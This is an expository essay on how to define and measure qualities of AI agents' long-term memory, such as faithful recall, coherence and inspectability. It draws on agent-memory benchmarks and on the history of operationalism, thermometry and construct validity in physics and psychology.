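# Measuring the quality of long-term memory in AI agents before its concepts are settled

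## What an AI agent's memory is and which qualities are in question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, because its weights don't change after training and its context (the text it is working from) is lost when the session ends. Developers therefore add an agent memory system, which stores information between sessions and returns it when the agent needs it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already remember preferences and past conversations this way, as Goel, Lavoie and colleagues note in *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing such systems.

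People who build and test these systems call a good memory faithful, coherent or inspectable, but they have no agreed definition of any of these words. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, can therefore produce a precise percentage for an ill-defined quality. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describes a fragmented field, in which papers on "agent memory" differ drastically in their aims, implementations and assumptions. Psychologists have long faced much the same problem in measuring intelligence and anxiety, and some of their methods also apply to agent memory.

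Sources disagree about what counts as an agent's memory. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), an engineering account of memory in the company's Claude models, deals with knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps across sessions. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments, that definition excludes changes to the model's weights, learning from examples inside a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarizes earlier turns to continue the same job. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, include weights and internal caches among the places where memory can be stored. They do not count a long context window or a search function alone as memory, because memory also requires decisions about what to store, when to update it and how to delete it.

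### One fact, from conversation to answer

Suppose a woman in Lyon writes to her assistant in March, "The job came through, so we're moving to Oslo in June." In September she writes, "Book me a dentist near home." Between the two messages, the information about her move passes through several steps, and an error at any step can lose or distort it.

The experience comes first and leaves a raw trace of messages, tool calls and results. The trace can already be wrong about the world. If the family puts off the move until October and she tells only her sister, the trace won't include the change, so no memory system could store it.

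At the write stage, software turns the trace into stored records. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this step formation and write it as a function F(M, φ), where M is the current store and φ is the material the session produced. Formation may drop the sentence as small talk, or keep "moving to Oslo" and lose "in June". It may record "lives in Oslo" three months before the move. It may also add a guess, such as "speaks Norwegian", which the agent will read as fact in a later session. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which presents its own memory design, criticizes earlier systems for blurring this line between evidence and inference.

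The write stage is hard because nobody knows, when a note is written, what will be needed later. Anthropic gave several Claude models a memory folder and had them play the video game Pokémon Red. 机器之心 reports that after about ten thousand steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's marker of progress, while Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 had recorded every battle and every item, and these records became outdated as the game progressed. The badge counts are weak evidence about note-taking because Fable 5 is also the stronger model at nearly everything else.

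Adding the Oslo record to the store does not by itself remove "lives in Lyon", and old records can do harm. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added records scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory.

Consolidation should deal with this by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what is no longer useful. It can also introduce errors, for instance by wrongly recording Oslo as a holiday destination because the memory mentions Lyon forty times and Oslo only once. Anthropic runs consolidation between sessions under the name "dreaming", and its experiments include examples of both damaged and repaired memory. In a legal task, several agents wrote to a shared table of contract clauses at the same time and overwrote each other's entries, so a brief based on the table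 covered only 41 of 57 graded facts. In Pokémon Red, Claude had noted a landmark on the wrong side of a mountain. In the run that kept this note, Claude slid back down the same slope three times and never reached the next city. In the other run, Claude got through after a dreaming pass compared the notes with the transcripts and corrected the landmark. This single pair of runs shows only that such a repair is possible.

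The agent then has to find the record. Hu, Liu and colleagues write retrieval as a function R(M, o, Q) of the store, the agent's current observation and the task. The request "Book me a dentist near home" shares no word with "moving to Oslo" but closely matches an old note about a dentist in the rue Garibaldi, so a search can return the wrong record. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that held a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. It selected the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when the rule was available. Agents may also answer without reading their memory. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering less than half the time, compared with nine times in ten for the later Sonnet 5.

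The last step is use, and loading a note does not guarantee that the model will act on it. The model can have the Oslo record in its context and still send the booking form with the Lyon postcode. According to the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent follows longer instruction files less closely.

A tester who sees only the booking cannot tell these failures apart. A booking with a dentist in Lyon could result from a dropped sentence, a stale record, a bad merge, a failed search or a note that the model had but ignored. A booking in Oslo doesn't prove that the memory worked either, because the agent may have read the phone's location.

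### Forms of store

In Anthropic's account, the store has four layers. The bottom layer contains transcripts, the raw record of what the user asked and what the agent did and saw. The second contains notes of what the agent judged worth keeping. The third contains wiki-like pages that group notes by subject and link them. The top layer is a short text that the harness, the software around the model, puts into the context at the start of every session. The woman's move would appear in the transcripts as her own dated sentence, among thousands of others. A note might read "Lyon to Oslo, June", a wiki page on her household might link that note to her job and her doctors, and the top layer might include only "lives in Oslo".

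The more complete layers of memory are harder to search. In *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean commentary on Anthropic's work, Park (2026) stresses that transcripts are the evidence to go back to when a note turns out to be wrong. Transcripts are also slow to search. In *LongMemEval-V2*, a benchmark built from the working records of web agents, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared two designs of their own. One kept the raw records as files and used a coding agent to search them for each question; it answered 72.5% correctly. The other digested the records in advance into pools of observations, events and strategy notes, and answered 57.8% correctly. The two designs also differ in how much processing they do at question time, so this result doesn't establish that raw records are the better store. An ordinary coding agent searching the files took about 182 seconds per question, nearly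 seven times as long as the design with digested pools, and the file-based design that Wu, Ji and colleagues built took only about a third less time than the ordinary agent.

Anthropic's test of wikis also had mixed results. Claude agents spent 128 sessions building a wiki from about 350,000 internal files from a software company, and Anthropic scored answers to 25 questions. Answers based on the wiki alone met 48% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for search alone and 61% for both together. With only 25 questions, the gap between 48% and 53% is weak evidence that search works better than the wiki. In another task, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of the documents it was supposed to condense.

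Two other common forms are the vector store and the graph store. In a vector store, software converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieval returns the records whose lists are closest to the query's. A query that mentions moving house therefore finds "relocated to Norway". But "lives in Lyon" and "lives in Oslo" also get similar lists, and that similarity doesn't show which one is current. A graph store keeps entities as nodes and relations as labelled links, such as "user, lives in, Oslo, from June". A program can then spot two "lives in" links with overlapping dates, if the write stage extracted the links correctly. Many systems mix these forms.

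The form of a memory also limits what a person can check. Han and colleagues rate stores outside the model as the easiest to interpret, correct and delete from, and memory held in the model's weights or internal states as the hardest to audit. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* describes a file-like system in which each memory has a path, developers can read and edit memories directly, and earlier versions are kept permanently after each change.

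### Three qualities and their readings

Provisionally, recall is faithful if what the system returns matches what it took in, a memory is coherent if its records fit together, and a memory is inspectable if a person can find out what it holds and why. The Oslo case shows that each of these definitions can be read in more than one way.

Take faithful recall. In April the user asks, "Where do you have me living?" and the agent replies, "Oslo." If the store contains "lives in Oslo", the reply reports the store perfectly. It misreports the user, who said June. Faithfulness to the store and faithfulness to the source are different properties, and a system can have either without the other: an agent that ignores the bad note and rereads the transcript would be true to the source while misreporting its notes. Goel and colleagues have the store in mind when they ask for "faithful and complete reporting"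 of stored memories. They add that their test of this presupposes that the memories survived being written. (One might also want recall to match the world, so that postponing the move until October would count against it. That seems a lot to ask of a memory.)

Coherence might mean that no two records contradict each other, or that the records add up to an intelligible history. A store with both "lives in Lyon" and "lives in Oslo" fails the first definition, and deleting the Lyon record fixes that. But the deletion makes the store less coherent under the second definition if the remaining records include a French dentist, a French bank and an unresolved tenancy dispute in Lyon, because nothing explains them any more. A store that records "Lyon until June, Oslo since" meets both definitions. Many stores will be less tidy, and whether they count as coherent will depend on which definition is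 used.

Inspectability includes both seeing what is in the memory store and tracing an answer to the records behind it. A user may be able to open a file, read "lives in Oslo" and learn which session wrote it (Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says its audit log records this). She still may not learn why the agent recommended a dentist in Lyon, because a list of records does not show which ones the model used. Another agent might cite a record for every answer but give her no way to see the rest of the store. If she can inspect the store only by asking the agent, what she sees depends on how faithfully the agent recalls it, so inspectability and faithful recall become hard to separate in practice.

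### Rival lists of abilities

The benchmarks have not settled what a memory should be able to do. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, with four competencies drawn from theories in cognitive science. The earlier *LongMemEval* (2024) lists five abilities of chat assistants. Its successor, LongMemEval-V2, replaces them with five others, which Wu and colleagues derived by asking what an experienced coworker knows about a workplace. HEAMS starts from what a memory system must provide to its user, and lists five requirements under performance alone.

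| List | What the history contains | What a good memory does |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley) | Long texts and dialogues, fed in piece by piece | Accurate retrieval; test-time learning; long-range understanding; selective forgetting |
| *LongMemEval* | Chats between a user and an assistant | Information extraction; multi-session reasoning; temporal reasoning; knowledge updates; abstention |
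| LongMemEval-V2 (Wu and colleagues) | Records of web agents at work | Static state recall; dynamic state tracking; workflow knowledge; environment gotchas; premise awareness |
| HEAMS, performance only (Goel and colleagues) | Mostly conversations | Task success improvement; useful retention; useful recall; useful consolidation; robust updating |

Some entries are near-synonyms. The move to Oslo would come under "knowledge updates" in LongMemEval, "robust updating" in HEAMS and "selective forgetting" in MemoryAgentBench. The wording still matters, because Hu, Wang and McAuley's definition of selective forgetting allows the system to revise, overwrite or remove the old fact, and a system that removed Lyon could not say where the user lived last year.

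Other entries on one benchmark's list have no counterpart on another's. MemoryAgentBench includes test-time learning, which means picking up a new skill from examples during use, such as sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. LongMemEval does not include this, but it does include abstention, which means recognizing that the history does not contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench does not list abstention separately. LongMemEval-V2 concerns experience of an environment. It covers where things are on a company's website, what changes after a given action, which steps complete a common task, which failures keep recurring, and which assumptions hold elsewhere but not here. Personal facts, such as the user's home address, do not fit naturally into these categories. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) lists ten abilities, including contradiction resolution.

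The authors also disagree about what each other's tests cover, evidently in large part because they check them against different lists of abilities. Hu, Wang and McAuley say LongMemEval covers one of their four competencies, accurate retrieval, on the grounds that most of its questions mainly require finding the right passage. Wu and colleagues say it covers three of their five abilities. Hu, Wang and McAuley present their own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, as covering all four competencies, but Wu and colleagues say it covers only static recall.

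Goel and colleagues place coherence under useful consolidation, the only performance requirement they mark "not covered". They found that no memory system led on every performance test, but none of those tests set out to measure coherence.

### Scales and quizzes

A bathroom scale can illustrate the measurement terms needed to describe this problem. Suppose a man wants to know whether he is getting healthier. Health is a construct, a quality that people can't observe directly and must infer from signs. He operationalizes it by weighing himself every morning. The scale has high reliability if it gives nearly the same number when nothing has changed, say 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 within a minute. Validity depends on what he takes the number to show. It is an excellent measure of weight but a poor measure of health, since weight lost during a week of flu would count as progress. The fault lies in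 his interpretation, so a more precise scale would not help, and it would be odd to call the scale itself invalid.

A memory quiz can take the place of the scale in this example. It has fifty questions about the woman's conversations, including "Where does the user live?", with an answer key and a rule for grading. The construct is faithful recall, and the quiz operationalizes it. If the same system with the same store scores 80% on Monday and 66% on Tuesday, the quiz is unreliable. That can easily happen because a language model's answers to the same question can vary, and the grader is often a language model too.

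Validity is harder to establish. One threat is that a model might do well without any memory. To check for this, Wu and colleagues put their questions to strong models with no history attached. The best model got 14.1% right, so general knowledge can hardly explain a high score on LongMemEval-V2. Another threat is that the test might leave out part of what it is meant to measure. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer LongMemEval looks for is a fact that someone literally said in the conversation, so the test cannot show whether a system has captured how a particular person reasons. This is a serious fault if the construct is "knowing the user", but not if it is faithful recall of statements.

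The experiments in *Hindsight is 20/20* show how easily a score on one construct can be read as a measure of another. The paper says they assess how well its system "maintains coherent memory across many sessions", but the data are answers to questions from LongMemEval and from LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations. A store that listed both Lyon and Oslo as the user's home, without dates, and always returned the newer record could answer "Where does the user live?" correctly every time. Whether its memory would be coherent depends on what coherence is. One answer is that coherence means nothing beyond the score on such a test, a view philosophers call operationalism. The other main approach is to state how coherence should relate to other qualities, a set of relations psychologists call a nomological network, and then test those relations.

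## Defining a quality by the test that measures it

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave operationalism its best-known form. In his laboratory at Harvard, he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent a new way to measure them, and then another as he broke his own records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, traces Bridgman's distrust of unmeasurable concepts partly to this experience and partly to Einstein. Einstein pointed out that saying two distant events happen at the same time has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to check it. Physicists had previously taken for granted that such events either happen at the same time or don't.

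In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", where an operation is something a person does to get a result. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly without regard to anything external. Bridgman called this idea meaningless rather than false, because every way of measuring time compares one thing with another.

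Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts the repetitions. For Bridgman, "length" means that procedure. But nobody can lay a rod along a mountain range, so surveyors sight distant points through a telescope and calculate distances from the angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines. Physicists calculate the spacing of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. Strictly, Bridgman says, these are different concepts and should have different names. One name works in practice because, wherever people can use both the rod and the light beams, the numbers agree as far as anyone can tell.

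Two ways of measuring length need not always agree. One way to measure a moving streetcar is to board it with a meter stick. In Einstein's way, observers with synchronized clocks stand along the track, and the two who are level with the front and back of the car at the same instant measure the distance between themselves. Both procedures give the same answer for a parked car, but at very high speeds the length measured Einstein's way shrinks and the length measured on board does not. Someone who had assumed that both procedures measured a single thing called length would have had no reason to expect this difference.

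### From psychology to benchmarks

Psychologists took up the idea more enthusiastically than physicists did. Its most aggressive promoter was Stanley Smith Stevens, also at Harvard, who worked on how people perceive tones. Many psychologists still relied on introspection, in which subjects describe their own experience in reports that nobody else can check. Stevens proposed that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". On this view, hearing one tone as higher than another means responding to the two differently, which an experimenter can record. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding. He never denied that hunger was also a feeling, but he needed something he could control. Bridgman disliked what Stevens made of his ideas, and by 1936 he had written privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens.

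The habit of defining a quality by its test continued after the philosophy behind it declined. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, calls the need for operational definitions practically an article of faith among psychologists, and gives the example of measuring anger by loudness of voice or by blood pressure. A man who goes silent with rage would count as calm if anger were measured by loudness.

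Few people who build benchmarks for language models would call themselves operationalists. But if a benchmark doesn't define the quality in its title, or defines it in a way that other researchers dispute, its users have little except the score from which to work out what the word means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) examined how common this is. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a first screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring method, and the claims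 its authors based on the results.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. On that reading, only 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept, but elsewhere in the paper Bean and colleagues give 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, so the exact count is uncertain. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the score was a valid measure of the phenomenon.

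These figures are rough because people can disagree about whether a definition is contested. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also predate the memory benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so the review has no direct count for agent memory. Still, there is little reason to expect a younger field with less settled vocabulary to do better.

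### If memory quality were a LoCoMo score

An operationalist who defines memory quality as the score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, must also specify a grading method, because testers can grade the answers in more than one way.

One method counts the words, or tokens, that an answer shares with the answer key. Let *p* be the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and *r* the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. The usual score is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). Suppose the question is when the user moved, and the key reads "She moved to Oslo in June". System A answers "June". Its one word is among the key's six, so *p* is 1, *r* is 1/6, and it scores 0.29. System B answers "She moved to Oslo in July". Five of its six words match, so *p* and *r* are both 5/6, and it scores 0.83. The other method uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads the key and the answer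 and decides whether they agree. A competent judge would pass A and fail B.

Asked which system has the better memory, a strict operationalist must answer that overlap-memory and judge-memory are different qualities, and that each system is better at one of them. Changing the judge model or rewording its instructions would define yet another quality. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts without end and defeat the purpose of science, which is to describe many phenomena with few concepts. Under this rule, a developer could not say that a memory system had improved since last year if the provider had since retired the judge model.

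Bridgman's partial answer was to let two procedures share a name as long as they gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. This is easy to check for benchmark scores by running both graders on the same answers. The shared name does no harm if both graders put the systems in the same order, but they don't for the Oslo answers. Hempel is surely right that nobody could work with a thousand memory qualities, but Bridgman's caution seems the better place to start for benchmarks. Two graders' results can both be called a "LoCoMo score" simply because the questions are the same, which is poor evidence that the graders measure the same thing.

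The philosopher Donald Gillies raised a more damaging difficulty in 1972. If the procedure defines the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is valid, since it is valid by definition. For example, LoCoMo's answer key contains some wrong answers. A system that correctly reports what a speaker said will lose marks on those questions, so under this definition it has a worse memory. Correcting the key would then change what the test measures rather than repair it. Nobody who works on memory systems talks this way, and they could not criticize any benchmark if they did. The psychologists who kept operational definitions in the 1950s, including Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, saw the problem and gave their concepts a meaning wider than any single test.

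The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that shows more clearly where that wider meaning comes from. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, but at those temperatures mercury boiled away and glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and he built a scale on the amount of shrinkage, starting from red heat. This was exemplary by Bridgman's standards, because the new procedure had its own scale. Yet everyone, including Wedgwood, wanted to know what his numbers meant in ordinary degrees, so he worked out a conversion, which put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees Fahrenheit.

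Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times a full red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell thought such figures absurd. Anybody who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, and neither the extra fuel nor the stronger draught could account for so large a jump. Daniell could argue this without a trustworthy thermometer for that range because temperature was already tied to fuel, draughts and the melting of silver.

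Memory quality is likewise tied to how a system behaves outside the test. If a system got the top score on LoCoMo but kept booking dentists in Lyon for a woman who lives in Oslo, its users would conclude, without needing a rival benchmark, that LoCoMo had failed to measure something that matters. They would be unlikely to conclude that bookings are irrelevant to memory quality.

Bridgman later softened his position. In 1938 he wrote that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein. His warning about stretching concepts has held up better than his theory of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Chang defends a moderate operationalism that addresses how to extend a concept to a new domain without reducing its meaning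 to a measurement. A developer might use a system's LoCoMo score, earned on questions about conversations, to advertise "memory quality" for a coding agent with a year of tool logs. This stretches the concept of memory quality much as going from house lots to stars stretches the concept of length. The system may work well in the new setting, but the score alone is no reason to think so.

### How amnesia split the concept of memory

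The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that critics of operationalism in psychology have mostly attacked a view that few psychologists held. Feest (2010) proposes treating concepts as research tools in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she argues that even Stevens and Tolman did not believe that a psychological quality was nothing but a test result. They suspected that there was something to study, picked a measure that might capture it, and used the measure to find out more. An operational definition in this sense is a first attempt, and what researchers learn by using it can lead them to other measures and a different definition.

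Her example is human memory. Psychologists long tested it by recall, in which a subject reproduces what was on a list, and by recognition, in which the subject says whether an item was on it. People with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, deep in the sides of the brain, do very badly on both. If memory were performance on those tests, these patients would have almost no memory of recent events.

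Doctors had long seen signs that this was wrong. *Implicit Memory*, a research review (Schacter, 1987), collects several. In 1889 the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff described a patient who had no memory of receiving electric shocks. When Korsakoff showed him the case that held the apparatus, the man said the doctor had probably come to electrify him. Édouard Claparède pricked an amnesic woman's hand with a pin, and she later refused to shake hands with him, although she could not remember the pin. These stories are weak evidence because nobody had controlled the conditions.

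In experiments from 1968 and 1974, Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz showed amnesic patients a list of words and later gave them the first three letters of each to complete, such as "tab" for "table". The patients were very good at completing the letters with words from the list, but on a recognition test they could not say which words they had seen. Seeing a word earlier makes people more likely to produce it, an effect called priming. *Specificity of priming*, a later review, reports that amnesic patients show normal priming even for items they recognize no better than chance.

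A sceptic could still hold that there is only one kind of memory, and that completing a stem is an easier test of it than recognition. A faint trace of "table" might be enough to complete the stem but too weak for recognition. This was the most popular explanation among early writers. It implies that anything that strengthens the trace should improve results on both tests, or at least not improve one while worsening the other.

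Experiments on people without amnesia went against it. In 1970 Winnick and Daniel, who were not looking for two forms of memory, had some subjects read words and had others come up with the same words from pictures or definitions. Subjects later recalled far more of the words they had come up with. But when the experimenters briefly flashed words on a screen, priming helped subjects identify only the words they had read. Graf and Mandler (1984) used the same word stems throughout and changed only the instructions. Subjects told to use the stems to remember the list did better if they had thought about the words' meanings while studying, but those told to write the first word that came to mind showed the same amount of priming however they had studied.

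Researchers therefore split the concept into explicit memory, which is conscious recollection, and implicit memory, which is an effect of past experience on performance without such recollection. Schacter uses the terms to describe what a person experiences at retrieval, and leaves open whether the brain has one memory system or two. Feest says that researchers at this stage had good reason to posit a new kind of memory but did not yet have a well-developed concept of it. Priming tests gave them a way to continue studying it.

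Bridgman would have distinguished recall from priming at once, since he held that different tests define different concepts, but he would also have needed separate concepts for completing stems, filling in missing letters, and identifying flashed words. The experiments gave psychologists a reason to distinguish recall from priming in particular, and so to avoid creating a concept for every test.

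Graf and Mandler's design would suit agent memory. A tester could keep the history and the store fixed and vary only the request, using "Where does the user live?" in one run and "Book her a dentist near home" in the other. If a new consolidation method raised scores on the question but lowered them on the booking, that would be a reason to stop calling both recall. If the two scores kept rising and falling together across many such changes in method, one name would be enough for now.

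### One name, many protocols

In the amnesia research, the two kinds of test gave such different results that researchers noticed, but differences between versions of supposedly the same test can go unnoticed for years. *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan, 2009) looks for such differences in laboratories that study the molecular basis of memory in animals. Each laboratory builds an operational definition of learning into its protocol, the step-by-step instructions for running the experiment. The protocol specifies what the animal is exposed to, for how long and how often, what the experimenter measures afterwards, and how large a change counts as learning.

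One of her examples is an experiment by Kogan and colleagues (2000) on whether mice remember other mice. Seven of the mice were normal, and seven were mutants with reduced levels of CREB, a protein that controls the activity of certain genes in nerve cells. Each adult spent two minutes with an unfamiliar young mouse and another two minutes with the same mouse the next day. An observer with a stopwatch timed how long the adult sniffed, groomed and followed the young mouse. An adult that remembers the young mouse should show less interest the second time. The mutants investigated it just as much as before, and Kogan and colleagues concluded that without normal CREB a mouse does not form a long-term memory of another individual.

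Sullivan grants that the missing protein may explain what these mice did under this protocol, but she denies that it directly explains another laboratory's results from different procedures, or "social recognition memory" in general. Protocols differ at least subtly between laboratories, mostly for idiosyncratic reasons, so two papers with the same phrase in their titles may be about different phenomena.

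Memory benchmarks can have the same problem. One team may feed a conversation to its system session by session, while another loads it all at once. One may retrieve five records per question and the other fifty. They may also use different models to write the answers and give the judge stricter or looser instructions. Both will report a LoCoMo score, but if the scores differ by six points, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the memory systems.

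Taken to its extreme, Sullivan's argument leads back to Hempel's endless concepts, since no two laboratories do everything alike. Bridgman had already considered this problem. He wrote that a full description of measuring with a rod would, in principle, include the rod's path and speed as it moves from one mark to the next. Physicists leave these out because experience has shown that they make no difference. Benchmark builders mostly lack that experience. They could get it by changing one detail at a time and reporting how much the scores change, provided they can tell a real change from noise. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

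### Thermometers without a known temperature

Someone who finds that two tests disagree still has to decide which to trust, and the obvious way to decide is circular. Chang describes this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. A thermometer shows the height *h* of a liquid in a tube, and its user infers the temperature *T* using a rule, *T* = *f*(*h*). The simplest rule assumes that the liquid expands evenly, so a height halfway between the freezing and boiling marks means 50 degrees. To test the rule, one would heat the liquid to a series of known temperatures and record its height at each, but knowing those temperatures already requires a thermometer whose rule is right.

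The choice of liquid makes a large difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, reproduces these readings, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns agree at the top and bottom only because the makers set every instrument to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads 26. An operationalist would say there are three temperatures here. A realist, who thinks temperature exists independently of thermometers, would say that at most one column can be right, but would need a further argument to say which.

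Testers of agent memory are in the same position. They would like to check a test of coherence by running it on memory stores whose coherence they already know.

Chang's answer is a process he calls epistemic iteration. According to The HPS Podcast's summary in an interview with him, researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to refine and correct it. Temperature measurement developed roughly this way.

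1. People began with touch, which is a poor guide but was the only one they had.
2. They built thermoscopes, tubes in which a fluid moved with warmth but which had no numbered scale. They trusted these because they mostly agreed with touch. Then they let the thermoscope overrule touch. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold, while the thermoscope gives one reading for both.
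3. Thermoscopes showed that freezing and boiling water stay at a fairly constant heat, so makers marked those two points and divided the space between them into degrees. Better thermometers then revealed that the boiling point shifts with air pressure, and scientists corrected the fixed point that they had used to build the instruments.
4. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He required only that instruments of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass drifted apart at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities hardly did, so he preferred air.
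5. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat. Physicists then used measurements made with ordinary thermometers to work out how far the air thermometer departed from his definition.

People improved thermometers without ever having one they knew to be right. Each standard only had to be good enough to help build the next, which could then correct it. Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, calls this "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification".

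For memory, the equivalent of touch is ordinary judgement. Most people would agree that a store with "Lyon until June, Oslo since" is in better order than one that lists both cities without dates, even if they could not define coherence. If a test mostly agrees with such judgements, people could come to trust it over some of them, for example when it finds contradictions that no reader would catch across thousands of records. Regnault's requirement carries over most directly. A tester can write two differently worded versions of a quiz and run both on the same store. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the quiz, and the tester can see this without knowing the true quality of the memory.

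Two problems could keep tests of coherence from repeating the thermometer's success. First, the tests may not converge as thermometers gradually did, in which case researchers may have to split the concept, as they did with memory. Second, passing Regnault's check does not establish what an instrument measures, since two LLM judges that both overrate confident wording would agree closely with each other.

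## Defining a quality by its relations to other qualities

To expose a bias that two judges share, a tester has to compare their scores with a different kind of measurement, one that should change with the quality or one that should not. For instance, an agent with a coherent memory store should rarely tell a user on Monday that she lives in Oslo and on Tuesday that she lives in Lyon. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how a set of such expectations can give meaning to a quality that nobody can define directly.

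Cronbach and Meehl sat on an American Psychological Association committee that spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what testers should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests are easy to check. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle cares only whether the result predicts good work, and can compare the result with the work. Qualities such as anxiety or rigidity have no such standard for comparison. Even a psychiatrist's rating can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk.

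Their main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two sets of numbers have no straight-line relation.) This result is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. In further results, X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

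### What a network contains

Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of its laws connect two observable things. For example, students whose palms sweat at the threat of failing psychology also tend to sweat at the threat of failing mathematics. Other laws connect a construct to an observation, or one construct to another, such as anxiety to concentration. The laws may be statistical tendencies. At least some must involve observations, or no result could count against the network.

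A construct gets its meaning from its place among these laws, so its meaning stays vague while researchers know only a few of them. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, saying that people will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws that involve it. This attitude is helpful for agent memory, where nobody can yet state more than a handful of laws about coherence.

The network also removes a restriction in Bridgman's operationalism, which let two procedures share a name only if they gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. No instrument can measure both the sun and the gas in a room, but physicists speak of the temperature of each because their theory ties the two measuring procedures to one quantity. Similarly, a chat assistant and a coding agent might both have a score for faithful recall even if their tests share no questions, provided both scores respond to the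 same kinds of error in the same way.

However, people who use a test have to agree on its network. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggression may convince the other that it doesn't. Coherence already has this problem. Someone who takes it to mean the absence of contradictions will consider a test sound if it rewards a store for deleting every mention of Lyon, but someone who takes it to mean an intelligible history won't.

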